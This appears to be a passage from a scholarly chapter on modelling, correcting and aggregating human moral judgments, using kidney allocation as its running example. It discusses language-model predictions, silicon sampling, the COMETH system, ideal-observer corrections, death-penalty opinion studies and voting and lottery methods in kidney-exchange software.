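A model might give a verdict that most people reject and still correctly predict that they reject it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests this with six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a member of their own family. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

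On average, the models answered yes more than 90 per cent of the time when asked what is right or what they would do. When asked what people do, they answered yes only about half the time, and less often the closer the culprit was to the witness. The models evidently had information about human loyalty that did not affect their own decisions.

The wording of the request therefore matters a great deal. The hybrid method predicts what people judge to be right, which may differ from what they do and from the model's own answer about what is right. A builder should ask the model what most people would say is right, instead of asking any of these three questions.

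The study's check against human answers has the same gap. For 80 of the cases, four annotators said whether the crime should be reported, while the models had predicted whether people do report it. The predictions correlated strongly with the annotators' answers, with an average error of about 23 percentage points.

Predictions are also least useful when people disagree, which is when a hospital most needs them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched people when most people agreed but failed to reproduce the range of views when they didn't. Prompting the models to consider more values narrowed this gap substantially.

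In the case of the surgeon at 3 a.m., the language model would have to predict one person's judgments. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave eight language models 20 of one person's choices about who should get a kidney and asked them to predict that person's other 20. Across 132 people, the models were right 51 to 64 per cent of the time, and several did worse with the examples than without them. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers was right 82 per cent of the time, and a decision tree 77 per cent.

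These scores for the language models are strangely low. Most of the same models had agreed with the majority about age and drinking, and those two preferences alone should predict the judgments much better than chance. One possible cause is a mismatch between the descriptions that people saw and those that the models received. Fitting a model to the judgments would compensate for such a mismatch, but a language model that relies on the literal wording would not adjust for it. Someone should repeat the test with current models before treating the low scores as a general limit.

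### Simulated respondents

In silicon sampling, researchers have a language model answer a questionnaire as if it were a particular kind of person, such as a woman in her thirties. A builder could use this instead of the survey.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, generating 30 versions of each person. The questions included 19 about whether various kinds of behaviour are ever justifiable and eight about immigration. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, but the simulated answers had only about a quarter of the spread of the real answers. The correlations between opinions also bore little resemblance to those among real respondents.

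Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, checked whether each real person has a close simulated counterpart. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the distance that 95 per cent of real people fell within by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

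On the US part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. Two purely statistical methods did better. One picked each answer at random from the real answers to that question, ignoring the person's other answers, and scored 1.16. The other also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions and scored 1.04. In further tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the first method or beat it in some settings, but no language model beat the second.

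The statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same people. A builder without survey data can't use these methods, but one who has already surveyed a hundred people may learn more from their answers than from thousands of simulated ones.

Both faults would damage a model of moral judgments. Suppose that 83 per cent of people choose one patient over another, while 97 per cent of simulated respondents do. The log-odds rise from about 1.6 to 3.5, so the difference between the patients looks more than twice as important as it is. If the simulation exaggerated the importance of every feature equally, the model would be overconfident but would still rank the patients in the same order. If it exaggerated drinking more than age, the order could change. Unrealistic combinations of answers would harm hierarchical models, which depend on data about which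 views tend to go together.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, works much better than asking it without fine-tuning. *Who Gets the Kidney?* fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's remaining ten choices. A second test used answers from a separate group, who also had the option of flipping a coin.

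| Model | Patient A or B: before | Patient A or B: after | Coin flip allowed: before | Coin flip allowed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

The best language model only matched a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about a case. This is not surprising, since the cases gave only each patient's age, number of drinks and number of dependants, and knowledge of language adds little to those numbers. A fairer test of what language models can add would describe the patients in ordinary prose, with details that a fixed list of features leaves out. For a survey with fixed features, the small model takes less computation, and people can read a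 decision tree line by line.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, which none of them had done before. They flipped roughly as often as people did, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Letting software find the features

A language model can also do part of the work and leave the prediction to a small model. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built such a system, COMETH, which learns the circumstances in which people condemn an act. They wrote 300 short scenarios, partly with GPT-4, about six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. These acts break three of the moral rules in Bernard Gert's list. Each of 101 people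 judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support".

COMETH processes the scenarios in four stages:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main act, and a clustering program groups scenarios about the same act.
2. Within each group, a second program puts together scenarios that people judged alike. Each resulting cluster is a "moral context".
3. A language model reads the clusters and names five neutral features for each, such as "armed attacker", then marks which features every scenario has.
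4. A small statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature. It uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a cluster, and predicts that cluster's most common judgment.

In the second stage, COMETH uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the judgments of a scenario differ from those in an existing cluster. This is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the three answers, where *p* is the share of people giving each answer to the scenario and *q* is the share in the cluster. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 18 per cent of people blamed him, 24 per cent were neutral and 59 per cent supported him. In the cluster to which COMETH assigned the scenario, the shares are 8, 33 and 59 per cent. The divergence is about 0.06, below the limit of 0.12. If the divergence had exceeded the limit for every cluster, COMETH would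 have started a new one.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH agrees with the majority judgment about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when the same language models are asked directly. Their detailed results show a smaller gain, from an average of about 44 per cent to 59. Two of the three models often failed to give a usable answer when asked directly, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The third, Qwen3-Next-80B, always answered in the required form, so it allows the clearest comparison.

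| Act | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH was far better on three of the acts and worse on the other three. On self-interested lies it did no better than picking one of the three answers at random. The comparison also favours COMETH because it had learned from human judgments of the same acts, while Qwen had been given none. The language model that chose the features was apparently given all the scenarios first, including those later held out to test the weights. Some features for stealing, such as "toys from peers" and "firewood from neighbor", look like descriptions of single scenarios.

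Compared with the hybrid method, COMETH automates the search for features, the editing of the feature list and much of the scenario writing. People still judge the cases. COMETH models only the majority's judgments, not those of individuals.

The most important change is in how the features are chosen. COMETH looks for features that distinguish acts people blame from acts they support, without asking people whether those features should count. In the farmer's case, it recorded "late at night" as a feature. That may stand for a real consideration, such as how threatening the stranger seemed, or it may just happen to correlate with people's judgments in the 50 scenarios. If people blamed poor thieves more than others, COMETH could list poverty as a feature, and nobody would have had the chance to reject it.

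### What people still have to supply

Language models could do much of the work around the survey. They could sort hundreds of free-text answers into categories, draft descriptions of realistic patients, or turn a doctor's notes into values for the listed features. People can check samples of this work.

People still have to say which features should not count and decide the contested conflicts. Modeling one surgeon also requires that surgeon's own answers. Since language models agree with people mainly on easy cases, a builder could use them to filter out pairs that nearly everyone would decide the same way, and ask respondents only about the rest.

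Testing a language model also requires human answers, and more often than testing a small model does. A small model with saved weights will give the same prediction next year, but a language model's prediction may change when the supplier updates it, when someone rewords the prompt, or when the patients appear in a different order. A hospital would therefore have to keep a set of human judgments that the model has never seen and repeat the test after every change.

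A language model's prediction could also replace the average for other nurses as the starting guess in a hierarchical model. Researchers could test this by fitting the hierarchical model to the nurse's first ten answers, with and without the language model's guess, and checking which version better predicts her next ten.

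## Correcting the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias

A model that reproduced all the nurse's answers would also reproduce her mistakes. If she wrongly believes that former drinkers soon lose their new kidneys, the model will give drinking as much weight as she does. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want a program to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. This is the most ambitious step of the method, and they had not run all the experiments it needs when they proposed it in 2021.

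### The ideal observer

The idea of an imagined judge comes from moral philosophy. In 1951 Roderick Firth argued that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone concerned, has no personal stake or distorting passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The definition doesn't refer to consequences or duties, so people with rival moral theories can use it without settling their dispute.

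Firth holds that an act's wrongness consists in the ideal observer's disapproval. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on a weaker claim. Roughly, we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Disapproval is then evidence of wrongness, much as a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is good evidence of a fever. The reading doesn't make the patient ill, and thermometers are sometimes wrong. The words "of the same kind" rule out arbitrary judgments. A rational observer would not condemn killing a bald man but approve of killing an otherwise similar man with hair. Hospitals may prefer a variant based on whether the observer would disapprove of a policy.

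The surgeon woken at 3 a.m. fell far short of this standard. Asking him to judge invented patients when he is rested removes part of the problem, but he may still believe something false, lose track of a complicated case or be prejudiced. A model trained on his answers would learn to repeat these errors.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the corrected result "artificial improved democracy", or AID. They consider it democratic because it rests on surveys of the public, improved because it corrects for common errors, and artificial because a computer program does the correcting. The word "democracy" is generous, because the result can go against what most people actually favour. If 60 per cent of the public favours one policy and the program predicts that 60 per cent of an informed public would favour another, AID selects the policy favoured by the hypothetical public.

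### Justice Marshall's prediction

Their model case is an argument about the death penalty. In 1972, when the US Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment and that, if fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Thirty-five states then passed new death penalty laws. When the Court upheld the penalty in *Gregg v. Georgia* in 1976, Marshall dissented. He admitted that the new laws had a significant bearing on whether Americans found the penalty morally acceptable, but he did not think they settled the question, because the opinion that mattered was that of an informed public.

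He cited a new experiment, which Sarat and Vidmar (1976) describe in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They asked 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, what they knew about the death penalty and what they thought of it. One group then read an essay on the weakness of the evidence that executions deter murder. A second group read about other problems, such as racial discrimination and botched executions, a third read both sets of material, and a control group read something unrelated. Everyone then answered the attitude questions again. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) reports that the procedure took an hour and that support fell substantially among those who had read about the death penalty, but a majority did not come to oppose it.

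Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that this study confirmed Marshall's hypothesis, but it confirmed only part of it. Information moved opinion in the direction he expected, which is enough to show that a survey of uninformed people can mislead. His bolder prediction, that informed people would reject the death penalty, did not come true in Amherst.

The prediction came true in a smaller study soon afterwards. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), in *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, recruited 39 Canadian undergraduates and gave some of them two weeks of reading, followed by group discussion. Kennedy-Kollar (2008), in *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion*, points out that only 21 students received the information and suspects that it mainly persuaded those who were undecided at the start. The reported percentages correspond to 10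 students in favour of the death penalty, 7 against and 4 undecided beforehand, and 5 in favour, 15 against and 1 undecided afterwards. At most four of the eight additional opponents can have been undecided before, so at least four supporters must have changed sides.

More information did not reliably produce larger changes in opinion. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) studied 190 students who took a course on the death penalty for two hours a day, five days a week, over four weeks. Support fell modestly, and most students still favoured the penalty at the end. Kennedy-Kollar's review describes the effects in Bohm's series of studies as short-term.

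Kennedy-Kollar also ran an experiment with 187 students. One group heard a lecture containing only points in favour of the death penalty, and the other heard only points against it. Average support rose in both groups. Students who had supported the penalty did not change significantly, while opponents became less opposed, even after hearing only points against it. Since this happened after both lectures, their content is unlikely to explain it. There was no third group that heard no lecture, so we can't tell whether answering the questions twice would have had the same effect.

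How much information changes people's views of the death penalty depends largely on why they hold them. Marshall expected it to have little effect on retributivists, who support execution because they think murderers deserve it, and the studies by Sarat and Vidmar and by Bohm and his colleagues supported his prediction. In 1983 Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross reported that most of the 500 Californians they surveyed would keep their view even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. But as Clarke and colleagues argue, retributivists have a reason to care whether the people executed are guilty. In their small pilot study, information about wrongful convictions slightly weakened support at every point on the attitude scale, though few people changed their views dramatically.

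### Correcting for ignorance

The kidney project would use the same kind of experiment, in which researchers either test how much respondents already know or give them different amounts of information (none, some, a moderate amount or a lot) and measure how their judgments differ. If a person's judgment changes when they get the information, their original judgment depended on not having it. If the person also agrees that the information is relevant, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the informed judgment to be closer to that person's real values.

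Suppose that former drinkers' kidneys last as long as anyone else's and that most nurses don't know this. (Both the fact and the numbers that follow are invented.) Researchers divide 400 nurses at random into two groups of 200 and tell one group the fact. Every nurse then chooses between a 40-year-old who had three drinks a day and a 60-year-old who didn't drink. The younger patient gets 95 votes from the uninformed group (47.5 per cent) and 138 from the informed group (69 per cent). The information has therefore raised the log-odds of choosing the younger patient by

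ln(0.69/0.31) − ln(0.475/0.525) = 0.8 − (−0.1) = 0.9

The patients differ by three drinks, so this is 0.3 per drink. Each point in the nurse's model adds 0.1 to the log-odds, so the correction reduces the penalty for each daily drink from seven points to four. Before the correction, the older patient leads by 21 points to 20. After it, the younger patient leads by 20 to 12 and has a 69 per cent chance of being her choice. Because of chance variation, the correction could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.4 points per drink, but the younger patient stays ahead across that range.

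The weak point is the assumption that this nurse would react like the average nurse. In the interviews about kidney allocation, some people counted drinking because of the risk to the new kidney and others because they blamed the patient. Information about how long the kidneys last addresses only the first concern. If about half the nurses would change by six points and the rest would not change at all, the average correction of about three points would be wrong for all of them. Researchers need to ask why a feature counts before they correct its weight.

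Researchers can also test a correction on new people. They would question another group of nurses who don't know the fact, predict how each nurse would answer after learning it, then tell them the fact and ask again. The correction is useful only if it predicts the new answers better than assuming that nobody changes their answer.

It is often simpler to tell everybody the relevant facts before the survey. A statistical correction is needed when that is impractical, for instance because there are too many facts or because the surgeon finished his survey before anybody discovered them.

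Some errors involve probabilities. Nobody can predict exactly how long a patient will live, only how likely the patient is to survive 10, 20 or 30 years, and many people reason badly about such figures. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct clear mistakes in reasoning about probability while respecting a legitimate dislike of risk. Suppose a surgeon prefers giving one patient ten more years for certain to giving another an even chance of 25. He could be making a mistake or being cautious, and we can't tell which from his choice alone.

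### Correcting for confusion

To detect confusion, researchers would describe each patient with three, six or nine features, or show many patients at once. Suppose a nurse gives waiting time much more weight when she sees nine features than when she sees three. She may have been overwhelmed and relied on one easy number. If so, the model should use the weight from the simpler cases.

But she may have had a good reason. One of the six extra features could be how soon each patient will die without a transplant, and she may think that waiting time should decide only between patients whose needs are equally urgent. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion may be hard to distinguish from this kind of sensitivity to context.

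A better experiment would vary the amount of material and the meaning of the features separately. Researchers could add six details that she considers irrelevant, such as the patients' favourite films. If waiting time still gains weight, the amount of material is probably responsible. They could then return to a short description and replace one feature with urgency. If waiting time gains weight then, she is responding to what the new feature means. Her consistency is another clue, because a confused person should give more erratic answers. Boerstler and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in surveys with four or five features, but surveys with nine might be different.

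The corrections for ignorance and confusion can also conflict. Correcting for ignorance means using the judgment people make with more information, while correcting for confusion may mean using the one they make with less. An ideal observer would take in all the relevant information without getting confused. No real person can do that, so researchers have no example of the judgment they are trying to predict and must extrapolate from the judgments of people who know too little or have too much to think about.

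Judgments that vary with wording or order raise a milder version of the problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would judge if they had seen both versions of a question. Researchers can check that prediction by showing people both versions.

### Correcting for bias

Leaving rejected features such as race out of the survey stops them from influencing the answers directly, but not through stand-ins such as post codes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure this leftover bias by comparing, for example, a black patient's chances with a white patient's when other features are equal. The people who run this check need to know the patients' race, even though the predictive model does not use it.

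A test for bias that compares patients with "other features being equal" should specify which features are equal. A model that isn't given race will treat two patients identically if they match on every feature it uses, however biased its weights are. The comparison can reveal bias only if the patients match on the features that ought to count and can differ on the rest. Suppose researchers pair black and white patients who are equally urgent, have waited equally long and would gain the same number of years, and the model chooses the black patient in 45 per cent of pairs. Some other feature is causing the model to favour white patients, and if that feature is the post code, the researchers can remove it from the model.

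If they don't match the patients on waiting time, the gap may widen, because patients with worse doctors tend to join the list later. Whether the extra gap is bias depends on whether a late diagnosis should put a patient lower in the queue. Statistics can measure the gap with and without matching, but a person has to make that judgment to decide which gap to correct.

### Who decides what counts as an error

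Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a good answer to the charge that they are imposing their own standards. People already criticise one another's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased, so they accept these standards, even if they apply them unevenly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare this to grammar. Speakers sometimes break rules they know, and correcting these slips does not impose a foreign grammar on them.

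Correcting predictions works well where the error is clear. Patients with advanced cancer who join early trials of new drugs often expect far more benefit than such trials usually bring. If a patient would refuse to take part once she knew the real odds, her consent rested on a mistake by her own standards. Another patient might want to take part however low the odds, so knowing them would not change his decision.

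The death penalty is a harder case, and it shows how much can depend on who supplies the information. According to Kennedy-Kollar, Sarat and Vidmar's essays clearly favored abolition and gave no arguments for keeping the penalty. The facts were also in dispute. In the 1970s the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution might have prevented eight murders. Marshall replied that the effect disappeared without the last five years of Ehrlich's data. Anyone informing the public in 1976 had to decide whether to mention the estimate, the reply or both.

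Marshall also needed more than facts to reach his conclusion. He thought that killing people because they deserve it denies their dignity, so desert can't justify killing them. He may be right, but a retributivist who disagrees with him isn't ignorant of anything. A program that corrected such people's views would be taking sides in a moral argument and presenting the result as what they really think.

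When a nurse wants to give a kidney to a patient with young children, pity may be distorting her judgment, or it may have made her notice how much the children stand to lose. Researchers could let her decide which by showing her the old answer, the new prediction and the reason for the change, and making each correction only if she accepts it. That would limit the method to corrections that people endorse, and it would take more of their time.

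### Whether informed people would agree

Kennedy-Kollar objects that Marshall's hypothesis assumes there is one truth about the death penalty and that people who learn it will accept it. People often give more credit to evidence that supports what they already believe. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper suggested in 1979 that showing the same evidence to both sides of a dispute may therefore push their views further apart.

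When each model represents one person, the corrected models of a nurse who holds patients responsible and a nurse who cares only about results will differ, but both can be accurate. The method does require each nurse's own answers to stabilise as she learns more. If 48 per cent of nurses choose the younger patient with no information, 62 per cent with some, 68 per cent with a moderate amount and 69 per cent with a lot, more facts will probably change little. If the share is still changing, or depends on the order in which nurses learn the facts, "what they would judge if informed" has no definite value to predict.

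Disagreement is a stronger objection to the claim that corrected predictions are evidence of what is right. If ideal observers, who are informed, rational and impartial, would still choose different patients, the surgeon learns only what an ideal observer with values like his own would choose. That is still useful to him, but it is weaker evidence of what is right than the term "ideal observer" suggests.

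### Advice to the surgeon

Correction makes the surgeon's disagreement with the model harder to interpret. If he disagrees with a model of his own rested judgments, he has departed from his usual view, but if he disagrees with a corrected model, either he is making a mistake or the correction is wrong. A program should therefore show him both predictions and the reason for any difference, such as the finding about former drinkers' kidneys. The reason takes only seconds to read, and it lets him judge whether that fact matters to him, which he can't do with a recommendation alone.

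People may follow such advice whether or not it is good. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment on kidney allocation, Lok Chan and colleagues gave participants random feedback on their decisions, presented as coming from an AI. They found some evidence that even this feedback influenced judgments, and that assessments had different effects when they supposedly came from human experts. So a surgeon's change of mind after consulting a program doesn't prove that the program helped. A proper trial would give some surgeons real advice and others random advice, then check which group's final choices came closer to the judgments those surgeons made when rested and informed.

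Stephen Cave and colleagues worried in 2019 that, over the longer term, people who depend on a moral AI would lose the skill of judging for themselves and find its mistakes hard to detect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that these dangers are overblown, can be reduced, and are outweighed by the mistakes such a program would prevent. They compare the program to satellite navigation, which drivers trust over their own instincts because they know they get lost.

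The comparison overlooks that a surgeon who gives a kidney to the wrong patient may never find out, because the operation can succeed either way, whereas a driver sent the wrong way eventually notices. The benefit they claim is also still a forecast, because nobody can count the mistakes prevented until the corrections have been tested. Some of the risk is easy to reduce. The surgeon could record his own choice and reasons before seeing the prediction, and a hospital could occasionally have its surgeons decide practice cases without the program to check whether they are getting worse at deciding on their own.

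## Combining many people's judgments and using them in a decision

A surgeon can consult a model of his own judgments alone, but a hospital or a national kidney exchange needs other people's judgments too, because it applies one set of priorities to everybody. It has to decide whose judgments to use and how to combine them when they conflict, and either decision can change who gets a kidney.

### Whose judgments count

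Freedman and colleagues took their scores from online workers, who may not represent the general population. For a real exchange, they would want experts to explain facts such as the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. But they doubt that medical training helps much in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. This suggests that doctors should supply the facts while a wider group decides how much weight to give each one.

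Patients know better than anyone what dialysis is like, but they also have a stake in the rules for allocating kidneys. A preference for younger patients would help a 30-year-old on the waiting list and hurt a 70-year-old, so a survey's result may depend on the ages of the patients it includes.

The number of people surveyed from each group can also change the decision. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public, 40 per cent of patients and 30 per cent of doctors would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. If a survey includes 900 members of the public, 50 patients and 50 doctors, and every answer counts equally, patient A gets 57.5 per cent of the votes and wins. If each group counts for a third, patient A gets 43 per cent and loses.

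Researchers have made both kinds of choice with data from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) counts every visitor equally, so countries with many visitors have the most influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead fits one model to each of 137 countries and counts each country as a single voter, whatever its size. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios.

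### Three nurses and one kidney

Three hypothetical nurses compare two patients. Patient A is 30 and had five drinks a day, while patient B is 70 and did not drink. All three nurses give the younger patient one point for each year of the age difference, so A gets 40 points. Two of them subtract nine points for each daily drink, which takes 45 points from A, so they prefer B. The third subtracts two points for each drink, which takes only 10 points from A, so that nurse prefers A.

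| Method | Result | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Give each nurse one vote | B wins by two votes to one | B |
| Average the nurses' weights | Each drink costs 6⅔ points, so A wins by 40 to 33⅓ | A |
| Fit one model to everybody's answers | A gets about 57 per cent of the answers | A |
| Follow one nurse, drawn at random | B has two chances in three | A or B |

The 57 per cent assumes that each nurse judges this pair many times and that each point adds 0.1 to the log-odds. The first two nurses are close to a tie and choose A 38 per cent of the time, while the third chooses A 95 per cent of the time. If each nurse always chose the option they favour, the pooled answers would favour B by two to one, so pooling gives extra influence to people whose answers rarely vary.

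Unlike a vote, an average takes into account how strongly each nurse prefers one patient. That seems to have some merit here, since two of the nurses are nearly indifferent and the third thinks that choosing B would be a clear mistake. But it also seems odd to give a nurse who sees merit on both sides less say than one who doesn't, and we can't tell from the nurses' answers which view is right.

The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The example gave a year of youth the same value for all three nurses, so a drink offsets 6⅔ years on average. Giving a drink the same value for all three instead would leave each nurse's judgments unchanged, but a year would then be worth one-ninth of a drink to two of them and half a drink to the third. Averaging those figures makes a drink worth only about 4 years. If a heavy drinker is 25 years younger than an abstainer, the abstainer ranks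 higher under the first average and the drinker ranks higher under the second.

### Averaging a million models

Noothigattu and colleagues built the largest system of this kind, from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. They fitted a separate set of weights to each visitor, then averaged the sets because a self-driving car would have no time to run 1.3 million models in an emergency. The car would add up the averaged weights for each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total. They intended this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle the choice.

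The single set of weights also avoids a problem with voting among more than two options. Under the Borda count, a common voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. In an example adapted from theirs, half of the voters rank five patients in the order P, Q, R, S, T and the other half rank them S, T, P, Q, R. For each pair of voters, one from each half, P gets six points and S gets five. If Q and R then become too ill for surgery, S beats P by three points to two, though nobody has changed their view of either. This can't happen with averaged weights, because each patient's total doesn't depend on who else is on the list.

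Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, for models like theirs, the option with the highest total is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that meets two mild conditions. The rule must treat all options alike, and moving an option up in somebody's ranking must never hurt that option. They therefore don't have to choose a voting rule, but only because averaging has already settled most of how people's judgments are combined. With the three nurses' averaged weights, every such rule favours A, even though two of the three nurses prefer B.

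To check how much is lost by averaging, they compared it with a Borda vote among the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas. The two methods picked the same winner 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten, so reducing 1.3 million models to one changed few results. But the vote let each model split its support. A model that gave A a 38 per cent chance would in effect cast 0.38 of a vote for A, and the three nurses would also choose A if their votes were counted this way. The test is therefore little evidence about cases in which a minority with strong preferences outweighs a majority with weak ones.

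The voters in that test were also models, and nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors themselves would have voted. Each visitor had made about 14 choices, which is very few for estimating the weights of 23 features. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, models fitted to 30 answers per person led to the right collective choice 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for models fitted to 100 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise. That is reasonable for careless clicks, but averaging will not remove a prejudice that many visitors share.

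### Drawing one view at random

An average of people's judgments may match nobody's view, and it never lets an unusual view prevail. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses random weights instead. It uses the kidney survey answers to estimate how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary across the population, assuming they follow a bell curve. Each time a new patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the software draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score everyone who could receive the donor's kidney. The weights don't represent the donor's own views. Most draws favour young patients who drink little, but some put other patients first.

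To compare methods, Freedman recorded the rank of each recipient's type under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). Across 50 five-year simulations, the median rank was 3.24 for the lottery, 3.66 for a single set of scores and 4.06 when the software gave nobody priority. All three methods matched about 62 per cent of patients.

The lottery's lead is almost guaranteed, because the same drawn weights are used to choose the recipients and to judge the choice. The effect on patients is more informative. With a single set of scores, patients of the most popular type almost always got a kidney. The lottery brought the chances of the different types closer together but still favoured the popular ones.

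When several solutions give the same number of transplants, software without priorities chooses between them arbitrarily. A patient might also object to missing out on a kidney because of one randomly drawn opinion, but this lottery at least makes the chance of missing out depend on how many people would support the decision.

Lotteries also give people no reason to misreport their views. If one of the two nurses who prefer B knew that her weights would go into an average, she could answer as if each drink subtracted 15 points. The average would rise from 6⅔ to 8⅔, and B would win by 43⅓ to 40. In a lottery, her answers matter only if she is drawn, and in that case honest answers serve her best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that lotteries among people are safe from such manipulation if each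 person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. A majority vote on each case is also safe from it, because each vote counts equally however strongly the voter claims to feel.

Their proof also shows that this protection can, in theory, lose almost all of the satisfaction that the best policy would have produced. This can happen when nearly everyone slightly prefers one policy and a few people care intensely about the opposite one, because a lottery will usually pick the majority's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues then examined four datasets of real choices. In the data on kidneys and food donations, people differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, while in the Moral Machine data and ratings of chatbot replies, they disagreed about the direction. None of the datasets combined a nearly indifferent majority with an intense minority in this extreme way, so the lottery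 lost only a limited share of the best achievable total satisfaction.

This is encouraging for kidney allocation, but it concerns totals over many decisions. The three invented nurses all count youth in a patient's favour and drinking against the patient, yet which patient gets the kidney still depends on the method used to combine their judgments.

### Using the scores only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues used their pooled scores in kidney exchange software but deliberately limited the scores' influence. The survey asked people to choose between one patient and another, never between one patient and two, so the researchers thought it would be wrong to let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their software works in two steps.

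1. It counts every transplant as 1 and finds the largest possible number, *Q*.
2. It searches again among the solutions with at least *Q* transplants and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

If *x*(c) is 1 when the software uses loop c and 0 when it doesn't, the second step is to

maximise Σ *x*(c) × (total score of the patients in c)

subject to Σ *x*(c) × (number of patients in c) ≥ *Q*

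with no patient and donor in more than one loop.

An example with four pairs shows why the limit matters. A patient with type AB blood, whose donor is type O, can join either of two loops. The smaller loop adds a type O patient with an AB donor and produces two transplants. The larger loop instead adds a type O patient with a type A donor and a type A patient with an AB donor, and produces three. Suppose the other patient in the smaller loop is a healthy 30-year-old who hardly drinks, with a score of 1, while the other two patients in the larger loop are 70-year-old heavy drinkers who have had cancer, with scores of 0.003 each. If the software only added up scores, it would select the smaller loop, and one fewer patient would get a transplant. With the limit, it selects the larger loop whatever the scores are.

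Freedman and colleagues ran 40 simulations of five years of daily matching, 20 with the scores and 20 without. Patients and donors joined and left each day, and each planned match had only a 50 per cent chance of going ahead, since real ones often fail when a surgeon rejects an organ or a late test shows that it is incompatible. Both versions matched about 61.7 per cent of the pairs. The two-step rule doesn't guarantee equal shares over the long run, because the patients matched today affect who is available tomorrow.

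The scores greatly changed which patients the software matched. Every type of patient had about a 62 per cent chance of a match without the scores, but when the software used them, it matched healthy young patients who hardly drank nearly twice as often as old heavy drinkers who had had cancer.

Nearly all of the difference fell on pairs in which the patient had type O blood, the donor had type AB, or both. These pairs are the hardest to match, because a type O patient can receive a kidney only from a type O donor and an AB donor can give only to an AB patient. Other pairs had a high chance of being matched with or without the scores. The scores would therefore have little effect on a 70-year-old drinker with an easily matched blood type, but they could greatly reduce the same person's chance of a kidney if that person had type O blood. Even when moral judgments are used only to break ties,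 they can decide whether a hard-to-match patient gets a kidney.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that the scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much good a transplant does. Freedman and colleagues shared this concern. They reran the simulation with scores that kept the eight types in the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed.

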